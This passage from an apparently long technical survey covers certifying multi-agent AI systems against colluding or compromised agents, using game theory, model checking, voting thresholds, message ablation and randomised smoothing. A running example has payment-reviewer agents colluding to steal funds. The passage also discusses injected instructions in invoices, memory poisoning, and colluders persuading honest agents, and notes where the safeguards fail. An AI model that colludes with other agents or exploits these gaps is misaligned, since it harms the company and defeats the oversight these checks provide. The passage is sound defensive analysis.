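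If the payoffs satisfy no such exact relationship, an algorithm only has to test the arrangements in which no player randomises, which takes polynomial time given the full payoff table. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, however, probably stays hard to find after small changes to the payoffs. Gatti and colleagues note that every game in a standard benchmark collection had either a strong equilibrium without randomisation or no strong equilibrium, so they had to construct hard cases. In their games with *m* actions per player, the only strong equilibrium can be made to mix any number of actions up to about half of *m*, and an algorithm that tries the possible sets of actions one by one may need on the order of 2ᵐ attempts.

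This result may be of limited use for AI agents. The argument changes every payoff independently, but payoffs in designed systems contain many exact ties. In a majority vote, for example, every outcome with at least four approvals has the same effect. The result also measures running time against the size of the full payoff table, so it does not help with a hundred agents. Even a fast algorithm will often report only that no strong equilibrium exists.

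Concavity, which roughly means diminishing returns, also makes design easier. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, study games in which each payoff is concave in the joint choices of every possible coalition. For coalitions up to a constant size, finding an approximately resilient arrangement in these games is complete for PPAD, the same complexity class as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Without concavity, deciding whether a resilient arrangement exists is NP-hard in general.

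Dangerous coalitions tend to violate this concavity condition. If the opener acts with probability *x* and the confirmer with probability *y*, they expect to steal 100*xy* thousand dollars. That is $100,000 when both probabilities are 1 but only $25,000 when both are one half, and concavity would require at least $50,000 at that halfway point. Agents that are harmless alone and harmful together produce increasing returns, so the favourable result doesn't apply to them.

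### Treewidth as the measure of difficulty

A joint strategy with the lowest coalition exploitability always exists, but Liu and colleagues prove that finding even an approximate one is NP-hard in compactly described games. This holds even when the only allowed coalitions are single agents. An algorithm can quickly find a correlated strategy from which no single agent gains by deviating, but finding the one that makes the best deviation as unattractive as possible takes much more computation.

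Their main result ties the cost to the treewidth of a utility dependency graph, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. The graph connects two agents if the actions of both affect the payoff of the same agent, who may be one of the two. A pipeline in which each agent's payoff depends on its own action and its predecessor's has treewidth 1. The seven payment reviewers have treewidth 6, the maximum for seven agents, because all seven votes affect the same result.

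To compute the treewidth, one arranges the agents into overlapping groups that form a tree. Every agent must belong to a group, every pair of connected agents must share a group, and all groups that contain a given agent must be connected within the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. Liu and colleagues give an example with five agents and a treewidth of 2, where the group {1, 3, 4} is at the top of the tree and the groups {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5} are below it.

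This structure allows dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and stores the answers for reuse. If each of the five agents has ten actions, there are 100,000 joint actions, but the algorithm doesn't have to check them all. It first finds agent 2's best action for each of the 100 combinations of actions by agents 1 and 4, then agent 5's best action for each action of agent 3. Finally, it goes through the 1,000 combinations of actions by agents 1, 3 and 4 and adds the stored results. This takes 1,000 + 100 + 1,000 = 2,100 evaluations.

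### The correlator and the deviator

The full algorithm by Liu and colleagues treats design as a game between two imaginary players. The correlator chooses a joint action for all the agents, and the deviator chooses a coalition and a joint deviation. The deviator's score is the average gain of the coalition's members, which the correlator tries to keep low.

The two players play this game for T rounds. In each round, both add up how well every option would have done against the opponent's past choices, add random noise to the totals, and choose the option with the best total. The noise in this method, called follow the perturbed leader, keeps the players from changing their choices too abruptly. Dynamic programming over the tree of groups finds the best option without listing all of them. The resulting joint strategy picks one of the correlator's T past choices at random, so the algorithm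 stores T joint actions instead of a probability for every possible joint action. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The running time is proportional to

T × (number of allowed coalitions) × (number of groups in the tree) × A^(w + 1),

where A is the largest number of actions that any agent has and *w* is the treewidth. The table applies this formula to a single round with 100 agents, ten actions per agent and 100 groups, ignoring constant factors.

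| Allowed coalitions | Number of coalitions | Treewidth 1 | Treewidth 3 | Treewidth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Up to 2 members | 5,050 | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Up to 5 members | 79,375,495 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

The running time grows only linearly with the number of allowed coalitions, but that number may be enormous. If any subset of 100 agents can form a coalition, there are about 10³⁰ coalitions, and the running time is impractical even when the treewidth is low.

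Some design questions require checking only a few coalitions. For example, a deployer may want to know the highest total payoff a system can achieve if no single agent may gain more than a given amount by deviating. Liu and colleagues show that their algorithm can answer this with suitable weights on each single agent and on the whole group. For 100 agents, that makes 101 coalitions.

No algorithm is likely to improve much on this dependence on treewidth. Liu and colleagues prove this with a reduction from graph colouring, the problem of giving each node of a graph one of *q* colours so that connected nodes differ. In their game, each node is an agent that chooses a colour, and each edge is an agent that earns 1 if the colours at its two ends differ. Each allowed coalition consists of an edge agent and the two node agents at its ends. If the graph can be coloured properly, the joint strategies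 with the lowest coalition exploitability are exactly those that always produce a proper colouring, so computing such a strategy also gives a way to colour the graph.

The lower bound assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm for satisfying logical formulas with *n* variables is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations of truth values. If the conjecture is true, no algorithm can reduce the factor A^w to (A − ζ)^w for any fixed ζ above zero. With ten actions per agent, for example, no algorithm can reduce 10^w even to 9.9^w. The bound applies even to coalitions of three agents. For approximate solutions, it also requires the standard assumption that randomness does not fundamentally speed up computation.

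The stricter form of k-resilience also makes the computation easier. It corresponds to scoring the deviator by the largest gain of any member, and the algorithm also works with that score. If the score is the smallest gain, as in Aumann's requirement that all members benefit, even an approximate solution is NP-hard to find, both for graphs of treewidth 2 and for games whose full payoff table is small.

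### Checking a sparse system without listing its coalitions

Sparse interaction can also reduce the number of coalitions to check. If a coalition consists of two parts with no edge between them in the utility dependency graph, neither part's actions affect the payoffs of the other part's members. The coalition's average gain then lies between the average gains of the two parts, so at least one part has an average gain at least as high as the whole's. To compute coalition exploitability, a tester therefore needs to check only connected coalitions. In a pipeline of 100 agents, only 490 of the 79 million coalitions of up to five members are connected.

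To find the worst damage, the tester may not need to list coalitions. This is possible if the agents act once, simultaneously and independently, and the system objective is a sum of terms that each depend only on agents within one group of the tree. The tester gives each agent one extra option, keeping its original policy, and uses dynamic programming to find the most damaging combination. With each stored result, the program records how many agents have deviated so far, and it discards any combination with more than *k* deviations. For the pipeline with ten actions per agent and *k* = 5, this takes on the order of 100,000 steps.

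The clique problem becomes easy in the same way. A clique in a graph of treewidth *w* has at most *w* + 1 nodes, because every clique must fit inside one group. If the company's split approval rights formed a tree, no three agents could all be connected to one another.

Gottlob and colleagues found a similar contrast between checking and design. Checking a strong equilibrium takes polynomial time if the groups formed by each agent and its neighbours can be arranged in a tree and the input lists each agent's payoffs for the actions in its group. Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is still NP-complete under the same conditions. A sparse system may therefore be easy to certify once someone has proposed a design, but finding the design remains hard.

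### Small systems, dense systems and long messages

An exhaustive check of seven reviewer agents is still feasible despite these hardness results. If each reviewer has two possible votes, there are 128 joint actions, and the 127 possible coalitions have 2,186 joint deviations in total. Liu and colleagues show how to find the lowest possible coalition exploitability from a full payoff table with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. For the seven reviewers, the program has 129 unknowns and 2,186 constraints, one for each deviation, and an ordinary laptop can solve it in well under a second. With 20 agents and ten actions each, the same program would have 10²⁰ unknowns.

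A large system with high treewidth isn't necessarily hard to check. A vote among 1,001 interchangeable agents has treewidth 1,000, but all coalitions of the same size can do the same damage, so the tester needs to examine only one of each size. The lower bound applies to algorithms that must handle every game of a given treewidth, and a particular system may have a symmetry that lets the tester skip most of the checks.

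Real deployments may also have more dependencies between agents than their diagrams show. If an overseer joins the pipeline of 100 agents and its payoff depends on what all of them do, every pair of agents affects the same payoff, so the treewidth rises from 1 to at least 99. A diagram of who reports to whom would still look sparse. A message board that every agent can read has a similar effect if each agent's payoff depends on what all the others post.

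Messages also count as actions, so free text makes A enormous. If the deployer replaces free text with a form that allows ten different entries, A^(w + 1) is only 10,000 at a treewidth of 3. Restricting what agents can send to one another, and whose results depend on whom, therefore reduces the computation needed to check a system and also makes the system harder to subvert.

The computational hardness of finding the worst coalition doesn't protect the deployer, because an attacker needs only one coalition that succeeds and may already know which two agents share an approval right. The tester has to account for every coalition within the limit, so almost all the work of an exhaustive check falls to the defence.

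## Checking a formal model of the system

Software can do much of this work once a defender has written the system down as a formal model. The model lists the states the system can be in, the actions each agent can take in each state, and the state that follows each combination of actions. The defender then adds a property to check, such as that two specific agents can never cause an unapproved payment. A model checker explores the model's states to decide whether the property holds. A constraint solver takes the model and the property as one logical formula and looks for values that satisfy it.

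If the property holds, the tester has a certificate for the model. If it fails, most tools can output a counterexample, which is a list of moves by which the coalition succeeds. The tester can then try those moves on the real system.

### What a coalition can force

Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic in 1997 as a language for properties of this kind. Its most useful formula here is

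⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F bad,

where F means "at some point in the future". The formula is true in a state if the members of C have a joint strategy that leads to a bad state whatever the other agents do.

Suppose the payment company adds an auditor to its shortcut for urgent payments. A release starts closed, and the opener can open it or wait. Once it is open, the confirmer can confirm it or wait. Once it is confirmed, the auditor either allows the payment or freezes the release. The model has five states (closed, open, confirmed, paid and frozen), and "paid" is the bad state.

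The model checker starts with a set containing only "paid" and works backwards. In each round, it adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be in the set. It stops when a round adds nothing. If all three agents collude, it adds "confirmed", then "open", then "closed", so the formula is true in the initial state. If only the opener and the confirmer collude, it adds nothing, because the auditor could still freeze the release.

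| Coalition | States from which it can force a payment | Can it do so from the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Opener and confirmer | paid | No |
| Opener and auditor | paid, confirmed | No |
| Confirmer and auditor | paid, confirmed, open | No |
| All three | paid, confirmed, open, closed | Yes |

The number of rounds can't exceed the number of states, so checking one coalition is fast if the model is small. The tester still has to repeat the check for every coalition.

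A "no" in the last column means that the coalition can't guarantee success, though it might still succeed. The opener and the confirmer get a "no" because the auditor could stop them, but if its instructions are to freeze only releases above $10,000, the pair can steal any smaller sum. To catch this, the tester has to write the auditor's policy into the model as a fixed rule. A "yes" is more conclusive, because it means the coalition can succeed whatever the other agents do.

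### One opponent who chooses the coalition

An extended version of the logic can express robust equilibria if every agent has a yes-or-no goal, but not if each agent's payoff is its long-run average reward. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) covers average payoffs in concurrent games, where all agents act at the same time and play never ends.

One example in the paper is a file server with two slots for waiting clients. A client earns a reward of 1 whenever the server is sending it a file. In one version of the program, the server checks the second slot only if the first is empty. A client can then reconnect as soon as the server closes its connection, take the first slot again and never wait. In that version, no arrangement between the clients is even 1-resilient. In another version, a client can connect twice and overwrite the other client's entry in the second slot.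 The most promising version serves both slots in turn and ignores a second connection from the address in the first slot.

Brenguier's construction turns a game with many agents into a game between two imaginary players, Eve and Adam. At each step, Eve proposes an action for every agent, and Adam decides what each agent does. Whenever Adam makes an agent depart from Eve's proposal, that agent is permanently added to a list of deviators. Adam therefore picks the coalition and its attack at the same time, and he can add members during play.

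To show that a joint policy is k-resilient, Eve proposes it throughout and has to win against everything Adam might do. The result depends on the final length of the list:

- With more than *k* names, Eve wins automatically, because the coalition is over the limit.
- With exactly *k* names, she wins if no agent on the list gets more than it would have without the deviation.
- With fewer than *k* names, she wins only if no agent at all gets more, since an agent that profits could join the coalition without taking it over the limit.

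For immunity, Eve must ensure that no agent off the list loses more than a tolerance *r* whenever the list has at most *t* names. Brenguier proves that a joint policy without randomisation meets a criterion if and only if Eve wins the corresponding game.

Suppose the seven payment reviewers vote every day, and each one that approves a fraudulent invoice gets a share of the money if the invoice is paid. Eve proposes seven rejections. Adam changes four of them to approvals, and the invoice is paid. Eve wins if *k* is 3, because more than *k* reviewers have deviated, but Adam wins if *k* is 4, because all four deviators have gained.

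The two-player game must track the list, so it can have up to 2ⁿ times as many states as the original, or about a million times as many for 20 agents. Brenguier uses the game's structure to avoid storing the whole game at once, and proves that deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete if agents don't randomise. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. It includes all of NP and coNP.

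If agents can both randomise and remember the past, no algorithm can decide every case, even with only three agents and one deviating at a time. Language-model agents usually do both. The problem becomes decidable again if agents randomise but respond only to the current state. If these policies are fixed, a linear program computes the most that a coalition can obtain for one of its members.

Brenguier's definition of robustness is weaker than Abraham and colleagues' because it requires resilience and immunity separately. The rule of rejecting all fraud is 3-resilient and 3-immune, so it meets Brenguier's definition for three colluders and three saboteurs. But three colluders and one saboteur can together supply the four approvals they need. A tester who wants protection against colluders and saboteurs acting together has to change Eve's objective.

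### CheckMate and blockchain protocols

Developers can't correct a blockchain protocol once it is running, and a flaw can cost its users a lot of money. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (Rain, Brugger and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checks such protocols for profitable deviations. The user supplies a game tree that shows whose turn it is at each point and what everyone gets at the end, and marks the honest history, the course of play the designers intend. Payoffs can include unknown quantities, such as a fee, so one check can cover every value that meets stated conditions.

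CheckMate gives each action a variable that is true if the players' plan includes that action. It then combines three requirements into one formula:

1. The plan picks exactly one action at each turn.
2. If everyone follows the plan, the result is the honest history.
3. The security property holds for all permitted values of the unknown payoffs.

Collusion resilience requires that no group of players can profit from deviating in a way the honest players cannot prevent. The constraint solver Z3 then searches for a plan that meets all three requirements. If it can't find one, CheckMate splits the problem into cases, such as a fee above or below some value, and tries each separately.

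A successful plan also specifies how honest players respond to a deviation, so the certificate depends on their responding that way as well as following the honest history when nobody deviates. If no plan works, CheckMate can output the group that profits, its moves, and the weakest extra condition on the payoffs that would make the protocol secure. In a small two-player example with unknown payoffs *a* and *b*, one player's intended move harms the other if *a* is below 2. The extra condition is that *a* is at least 2 and *b* is at least 0.

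Rain and colleagues tested the tool on 15 games, five of which describe blockchain protocols. These include the closing and routing phases of the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin. The table gives the time in seconds to check four security properties, including collusion resilience.

| Game | Players | Nodes in the tree | 2023 prototype | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 4 | 92 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
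| Closing | 2 | 221 | 9.60 | 0.34 |
| 3-Player Routing | 3 | 21,688 | 242.54 | 6.83 |
| Unlocking Routing | 5 | 36,113 | 478.58 | 10.85 |
| Tic-tac-toe without symmetric branches | 2 | 58,748 | 254.87 | 107.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe in full | 2 | 549,946 | over an hour | over an hour |

The five-player routing protocol is not collusion resilient. CheckMate found a known weakness called the wormhole attack, in which two intermediaries on a payment's route bypass the honest ones between them and keep the fees those honest intermediaries would have earned. No condition on the payoffs fixes this, so the designers would have to change the protocol's structure. In the auction, the auctioneer and one bidder can collude to guarantee that the bidder gets the item.

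The input format cannot specify that a player does not see an earlier move. An honest player in the model can therefore respond to a secret deal that a real agent would never notice, which makes the certificate too optimistic for systems with hidden actions.

The tree also grows quickly with the number of actions. If the seven reviewers vote one after another, the tree has 128 endings. If each also attaches one of 50 prepared comments, it has 10¹⁴.

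### Putting trained agents into the model

A tester who wants to know how particular trained agents behave can put their policies into the model. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) does this for teams of small neural networks. Starting from the initial state, the method computes each network's action, adds only the states that can follow, and repeats the process for each new state. The resulting model contains chance events, such as machine breakdowns, but no choices, so a model checker can compute the exact probability of any failure.

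Building the agents' trained policies into the model makes it much smaller. In one example, a team of agents ran a simulated factory with four machines, whose full model has about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions. A standard model checker ran out of memory after 22 minutes on the full model. With the trained policies built in, only 11,629 states remained, and the check took two hours and 20 minutes. It found that the agents had only a 58% probability of finishing all their jobs.

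Gross and colleagues then added noise to what every agent observed, shifting each number by up to 0.1 in the direction meant to disrupt the agent's choice. As a defence, they tested a second neural network designed to remove the noise. The last row of the table comes from a game in which three agents share forks and fail if two grab the same fork or one starves.

| Failure | Normal operation | Noise | Defence without noise | Noise and defence |
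|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory runs out of money | 0.4% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Two machines work on the same job | 22% | 26% | 22% | 22% |
| Trains fail to arrive | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Agents with shared forks fail | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the fork game, the defence made failure certain even without an attack, so a tester has to verify defences as well as the agents they protect.

These probabilities are exact for only one way of generating noise. Other noise of the same size might do more damage, so they are lower bounds on the worst case. They also don't measure what a coalition could do, because every agent kept its trained policy and only its observations changed.

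A tester could extend the method to coalitions by fixing only the outsiders' policies and leaving the members free to take any action. For a system that fits in memory, the model checker would then find the coalition's best joint attack exactly. The model would be larger, though, because free members can reach states that the trained team never visits.

The method handled up to 18 agents in the fork game. Each agent has two actions, so with 18 agents the program has to go through 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations of actions for every state it adds. The method also requires agents that respond only to their current observations, and it replaces a randomised policy with its most likely action.

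### Why language-model agents don't fit

The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem known as state explosion. Seven agents with ten internal states each have 10 million joint states, and 20 such agents have 10²⁰. For a language-model agent, the state includes all the text it has read. Even 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts, so a complete model of even one agent is infeasible.

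A tester could use a cruder model in which a reviewer is either "persuaded" or "not persuaded", but someone then has to measure how often each kind of message persuades the reviewer. The measurements cover only the messages the tester tried, and colluders can look for others that work better. A proof based on such a model therefore has the same weakness as an attack search, though its mathematical form makes the weakness easy to overlook.

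The tester can avoid this problem by making no assumption about what the agents will do. In this formal model, every language-model agent may take any action that the surrounding software allows, at any time, so the model checker covers whatever a real agent does. If the formal model describes the software correctly, a property that holds in it holds for any agents, including copies of one language model that all collude.

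### Verifying the rules around the agents

Payment rules suit this approach. Suppose ordinary software limits total payments to $50,000 a day. For each request, it reads the day's total, checks the limit, pays, and then records the new total. Each agent can have only one request open at a time, so testing agents one by one reveals no fault. But if two agents each request $30,000 at the same moment, the software may read a total of zero for both requests and pay out $60,000. If seven agents each request the full $50,000 at once, it could pay out $350,000.

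A model checker finds this flaw because it tries every order in which the steps can happen. The company can fix the flaw by making the check and the update a single step that nothing can interrupt. The checker can then prove that no coalition, however large, can take more than $50,000 a day through this system. If damage means money stolen through the system, this amount is an upper bound on D(k) for every *k*.

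Permissions need a similar check because agents may be able to gain new ones. If the confirmer can also edit the table of access rights, it can give itself the right to open releases and then use the shortcut without another agent's help. To find such cases, the tester starts with the rights a coalition holds, adds every right it can grant itself, and repeats until nothing changes. The calculation is small enough to run easily on all 4,950 pairs among a hundred agents.

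For message routing, the tester draws a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that can read its output, whether through direct messages, shared files or stored memory. If no path leads from the agent that reads invoices to the payroll agent, an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot reach payroll through the channels in the graph. The number of agents reachable from the invoice reader also helps the company choose *k*, since all of them might act on the same malicious instruction.

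These proofs fail if the real system has a channel or permission that the model leaves out, so the company should generate the model from its actual settings where it can. The proofs also don't show whether the reviewers will recognise a fraudulent invoice. A coalition that persuades the reviewers can still steal up to $50,000 a day. The company can reduce that loss by making the reviewers harder to persuade or by lowering the daily limit.

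## Guarantees from majority votes and randomisation

The voting rule itself can limit what colluders achieve, and the proof needs neither a model of the reviewers nor a list of coalitions. Suppose six of the seven reviewers reject a payment and one approves it, so the rejections lead by five. A reviewer that switches sides takes a vote from the larger group and adds it to the smaller one, which cuts the lead by two. Two switches leave a result of four to three, and a third reverses it. In general, if the winning option has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, no *k* voters can change the result by changing their own votes when

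a − b > 2k.

This one inequality covers all 21 pairs of reviewers. With 1,001 agents and a vote of 700 to 301, it covers all of the more than 10²⁰⁰ possible coalitions of up to 199 members.

The company sees only the votes as cast, which may already include colluders' votes, but the inequality still helps. If at most two reviewers are corrupt and the vote is six to one, replacing the corrupt votes with honest ones would not change the outcome. The honest reviewers may all have made the same mistake, however, so the certificate shows only that the coalition didn't decide the outcome.

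Because the lead differs from one payment to the next, a company that wants protection against two colluders needs a rule for close votes. It could pay automatically only if at least six reviewers approve, and send every other payment to a person. At least four approvals must then come from honest reviewers. If each honest reviewer wrongly approves fraud one time in ten, as before, two colluders get a fraudulent invoice paid automatically 0.046% of the time, compared with 8.1% under a simple majority.

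The rule's drawback is that it sends some legitimate payments to a person. If honest reviewers also wrongly reject one legitimate invoice in ten, this happens to about 15% of legitimate payments even when nobody colludes. Two colluders who always reject can send every payment to a person.

Unlike these percentages, the inequality does not assume independent errors, so it holds even for copies of one model. It does require honest votes to stay the same whatever the colluders do.

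### Votes cast after a discussion

Discussion breaks this requirement. Suppose each colluder can change the votes of *r* honest reviewers as well as its own. The condition becomes

a − b > 2k(1 + r),

where *a* and *b* are the votes the group would have cast without any colluders. If one colluder can persuade two others, the right-hand side is 6, and a lead of five is no longer enough. The colluder and the two reviewers it persuades turn six rejections and one approval into three rejections and four approvals. Nobody has a proven upper limit on *r* for language models, and the company can no longer observe the original lead, because it sees only the votes that follow the discussion.

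Those later votes can look much safer than they are. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents agreed unanimously in 39.5% of 291 cases before debating and in 95.2% after one round. If the seven reviewers behaved like this, nearly every vote would appear to withstand three colluders, regardless of why the reviewers agreed. Most of the convergence came from giving the agents a second look and showing them the others' verdicts. Reading the full debate added only 4.3 percentage points. Hiding the comments but showing a running tally would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

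In tests of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate produced more unanimous errors and only limited gains in accuracy. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, further rounds also reduced the number of effectively independent voters. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from debate. It models the agents' average accuracy as a martingale, meaning that the expected accuracy after the next round equals the current accuracy.

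The simplest remedy is to collect sealed votes before any discussion and apply the inequality to them. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but it works only if the colluders have no earlier route to the honest reviewers. A colluder that can edit the invoice summary or a shared memory file may influence all of them before they vote. The company can look for such routes in the message-routing graph.

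### Deciding from small subsets of messages

Many agents need information that only other agents have. Sun, Zheng and colleagues designed a defence for such agents, the ablated message ensemble, in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022). It is called "ablated" because the agent leaves out some of the messages it has received each time it computes an action.

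During training, the agent learns to act on its own observations and a random subset of *s* messages. In use, it receives *M* messages, of which *k* may come from colluders and contain anything. The agent computes one action from each possible subset of *s* messages. If it chooses from a fixed list of actions, it takes the most common result. If its actions are numbers, such as a speed, it takes the median.

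Let B(M, s) be the number of ways to choose *s* messages from *M*. Exactly B(M − k, s) of the subsets contain no hostile message. For a fixed list of actions, the certificate holds if

votes for the winning action > B(M, s) − B(M − k, s).

The right-hand side counts the subsets with at least one hostile message. If the winner has more votes than that, at least one clean subset must have recommended it. For numerical actions, the condition is

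B(M − k, s) > ½ B(M, s).

Clean subsets then form a majority, so the median lies between the lowest and highest actions that they recommend.

Nine incoming messages form 36 two-message subsets. Two colluders can affect 15 of them, so the winning action needs at least 16 votes. The next table, calculated from the second condition, shows how larger subsets weaken the protection.

| Messages in each subset | Number of subsets | Most colluders tolerated among nine senders |
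|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 |

An agent that reads one message at a time tolerates the most colluders but cannot combine information from different senders. Sun and colleagues found that larger subsets of messages gave higher rewards when there was no attack.

The certificate does not mean that the agent acts as it would have without the attack. If 20 clean subsets split evenly between two good actions and a 21st recommends a bad action, the colluders can add their 15 votes to the bad one and win with 16. Medians have a similar weakness. Suppose 11 clean subsets advise a vehicle to steer left around an obstacle and 10 advise it to steer right. If the 15 contaminated subsets all advise driving straight ahead, the median is straight ahead, which is within the certified range but makes the vehicle hit the obstacle.

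Sun and colleagues also derive guarantees for the total reward. With a fixed list of actions, if the condition holds at every step, an attack cannot push the reward below the worst that the agent could get from an unlucky choice of clean subsets. With numerical actions, the attack can reduce the expected reward by at most

(ε + γVδ) / (1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the certified range, and δ is the largest total difference in the probabilities of the next state. V is the highest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor. This bound can easily be useless. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, then V is 100, and a δ of only 0.01 allows a loss of 99 even when ε is zero.

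The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In one task, nine agents searched for food and told one another where they had seen it. In another, ten distributors shared information about customer demand. Sun and colleagues trained attackers to send messages that minimised one victim's reward. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages. With subsets of two, the defended agents earned about the same reward against one or two attackers as they did without an attack. They also did better than the undefended agents against three attackers, a number the certificate doesn't cover.

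In both tasks, however, the agents' actions did not affect one another, so the attackers could do harm only through messages. The certificate also assumes that honest senders' messages are sound. If colluders deceive an honest agent and it passes the falsehood on, that message is also hostile and counts towards *k*.

The defence runs the policy once per subset for every decision. With nine senders and subsets of two, that means 36 runs, which take little compute for a small neural network but may take a lot for a large language model. With 99 incoming messages and subsets of five, the number rises to 71.5 million. The agent can sample some of the subsets instead, but then the guarantee is only probabilistic. If two of the nine senders collude, most of the subsets in a random sample of five are free of colluders just 66% of the time. Small risks also accumulate over a long task. A guarantee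 that holds with probability 99.9% at each step, independently of the other steps, holds throughout 200 steps with probability 82%.

### Adding noise to what agents observe

Randomised smoothing protects against small errors in an agent's input. The agent adds random noise to the input many times, computes an action for each noisy version, and takes the most frequent one. If that action has a clear lead over the others, a slight shift in the original input cannot change the result. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from single agents to teams.

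Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p* a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent action, and *q* an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The action stays the same for every change to the input of length at most

d = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the radius *d* is about 0.13.

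Each agent has its own radius, and the team's radius is the smallest one. Mu and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 noisy samples. If each agent's certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of four is wrong can reach 4%, so the method has to correct for the number of tests. One version applies a more lenient test to agents whose own action makes little difference to the team's reward, which is risky when agents collude. In the payment company, the opener and the confirmer each make no difference alone, so both would get the lenient test.

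Where the method cannot certify a choice, it follows both the most frequent action and the runner-up, then reports the lowest total reward it finds as the guaranteed reward. In the four-agent game Switch, increasing the noise level σ from 0.03 to 0.1 raised the certified radius of a team trained with the VDN method from 0.0147 to 0.036 but reduced its guaranteed reward from 19.4 to 14. A team trained with another method, QMIX, had a radius of 0.038 at the higher noise level and a guaranteed reward of −20. It also scored −20 under an actual attack, so the certificate mainly showed that the team consistently performed poorly.

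Smoothing covers small errors in every agent's observations at once, such as when all the sensors in a warehouse are slightly inaccurate, but not Byzantine agents or arbitrary lies. If messages are numbers between 0 and 1, a liar can shift one by a full unit. With noise at σ = 0.1, even 10,000 samples that all agree certify a radius of only about 0.33 at 99% confidence. Covering a full-unit shift would take several times as much noise, which would obscure most of the honest information.

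*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied randomised smoothing to language-model agents. Ten GPT-3.5-Turbo agents, arranged in a ring, each held a number between 0 and 1 and tried to agree on a common value. As a defence, an agent questioned its neighbours repeatedly with slightly altered inputs, discarded the most extreme answers and averaged the rest. It then did the same with its own decision, taking more samples when the first few answers varied widely. Malicious agents moved the normal ones away from their undisturbed values by 0.1251 on average without the defence and by 0.0129 with it.

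The accompanying theorem covers only false information within a limited distance of the truth. For malicious agents, Hu and colleagues state that the tolerable share is proportional to the certified radius divided by the size of the largest lie, but they give no constant, so the formula doesn't yield a number of agents. The theorem also applies to the most frequent decision, while the agents act on an average, which may fall outside the certified region. Repeated questioning works best against inconsistent answers, but a colluder can tell the same lie every time.

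### Counting compromised language-model agents

Some certificates from 2026 apply to language models and allow arbitrary content, but not all of them are stated in terms of the number of compromised agents. *SMSR* (2026) protects an agent's stored memory by taking the majority verdict over several runs, each of which reads a random subset of the retrieved entries. A malicious majority is possible only if at least half the runs contain a poisoned entry. For a typical deployment with 20 retrieved entries, the probability of a malicious majority is at most 10.4% with five runs. This guarantee assumes a limit on the number of poisoned entries, and one compromised agent with permission to write to the memory could add many of them.

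*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) assumes that at most *f* of *m* agents are malicious and that these may coordinate their answers. A trusted manager gives all *m* agents the same task. Written answers are rarely identical, so the manager cannot just count votes. Instead, the paper's method, SecMAS, converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of every pair. An answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the *m* − *f* − 2 answers closest to it. The manager selects the answer with the highest score.

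The guarantee assumes that honest answers usually lie close to the correct one. If every honest answer has a similarity above 1 − ε to the correct answer, where 1 means the same direction in the embedding space, then the selected answer has a similarity above

1 − K²ε, where K = 1 + 2√[(m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)].

This formula holds only if *f* is less than (m − 1)/2. With ten agents, K² is 9 for one malicious agent, 10.2 for two and 25 for four. Two malicious agents weaken the guarantee only slightly more than one does, but the honest answers have to be very close to the correct answer. With two malicious agents, if the honest answers have a similarity of 0.98 to the correct answer, the selected answer has a similarity of at least 0.80. If the honest answers have a similarity of only 0.90, the bound falls to about −0.02, which guarantees almost nothing.

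SecMAS had the lowest attack success rates of the aggregation rules that Wang and colleagues tested with two malicious agents in a group of ten. But relying on similar meaning is a poor safeguard when a small detail matters, because the guarantee allows the selected answer to come from a malicious agent, and a payment report with one altered account number may have almost the same embedding as the correct one. A sealed vote is safer for a yes-or-no decision.

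The limit on *f* also applies to each group separately. The test systems had four groups of ten agents. Five colluders are only an eighth of the 40 agents, but if all five are in one group, the guarantee for that group's task no longer holds. A company therefore has to consider the worst distribution of colluders across the groups as well as their total number.

### What each guarantee requires

In the voting methods, trusted software counts the answers; agents that must reach agreement over a network face other thresholds.

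| Method | Main assumption | Coalition tolerated | Cost per decision | Loss of normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
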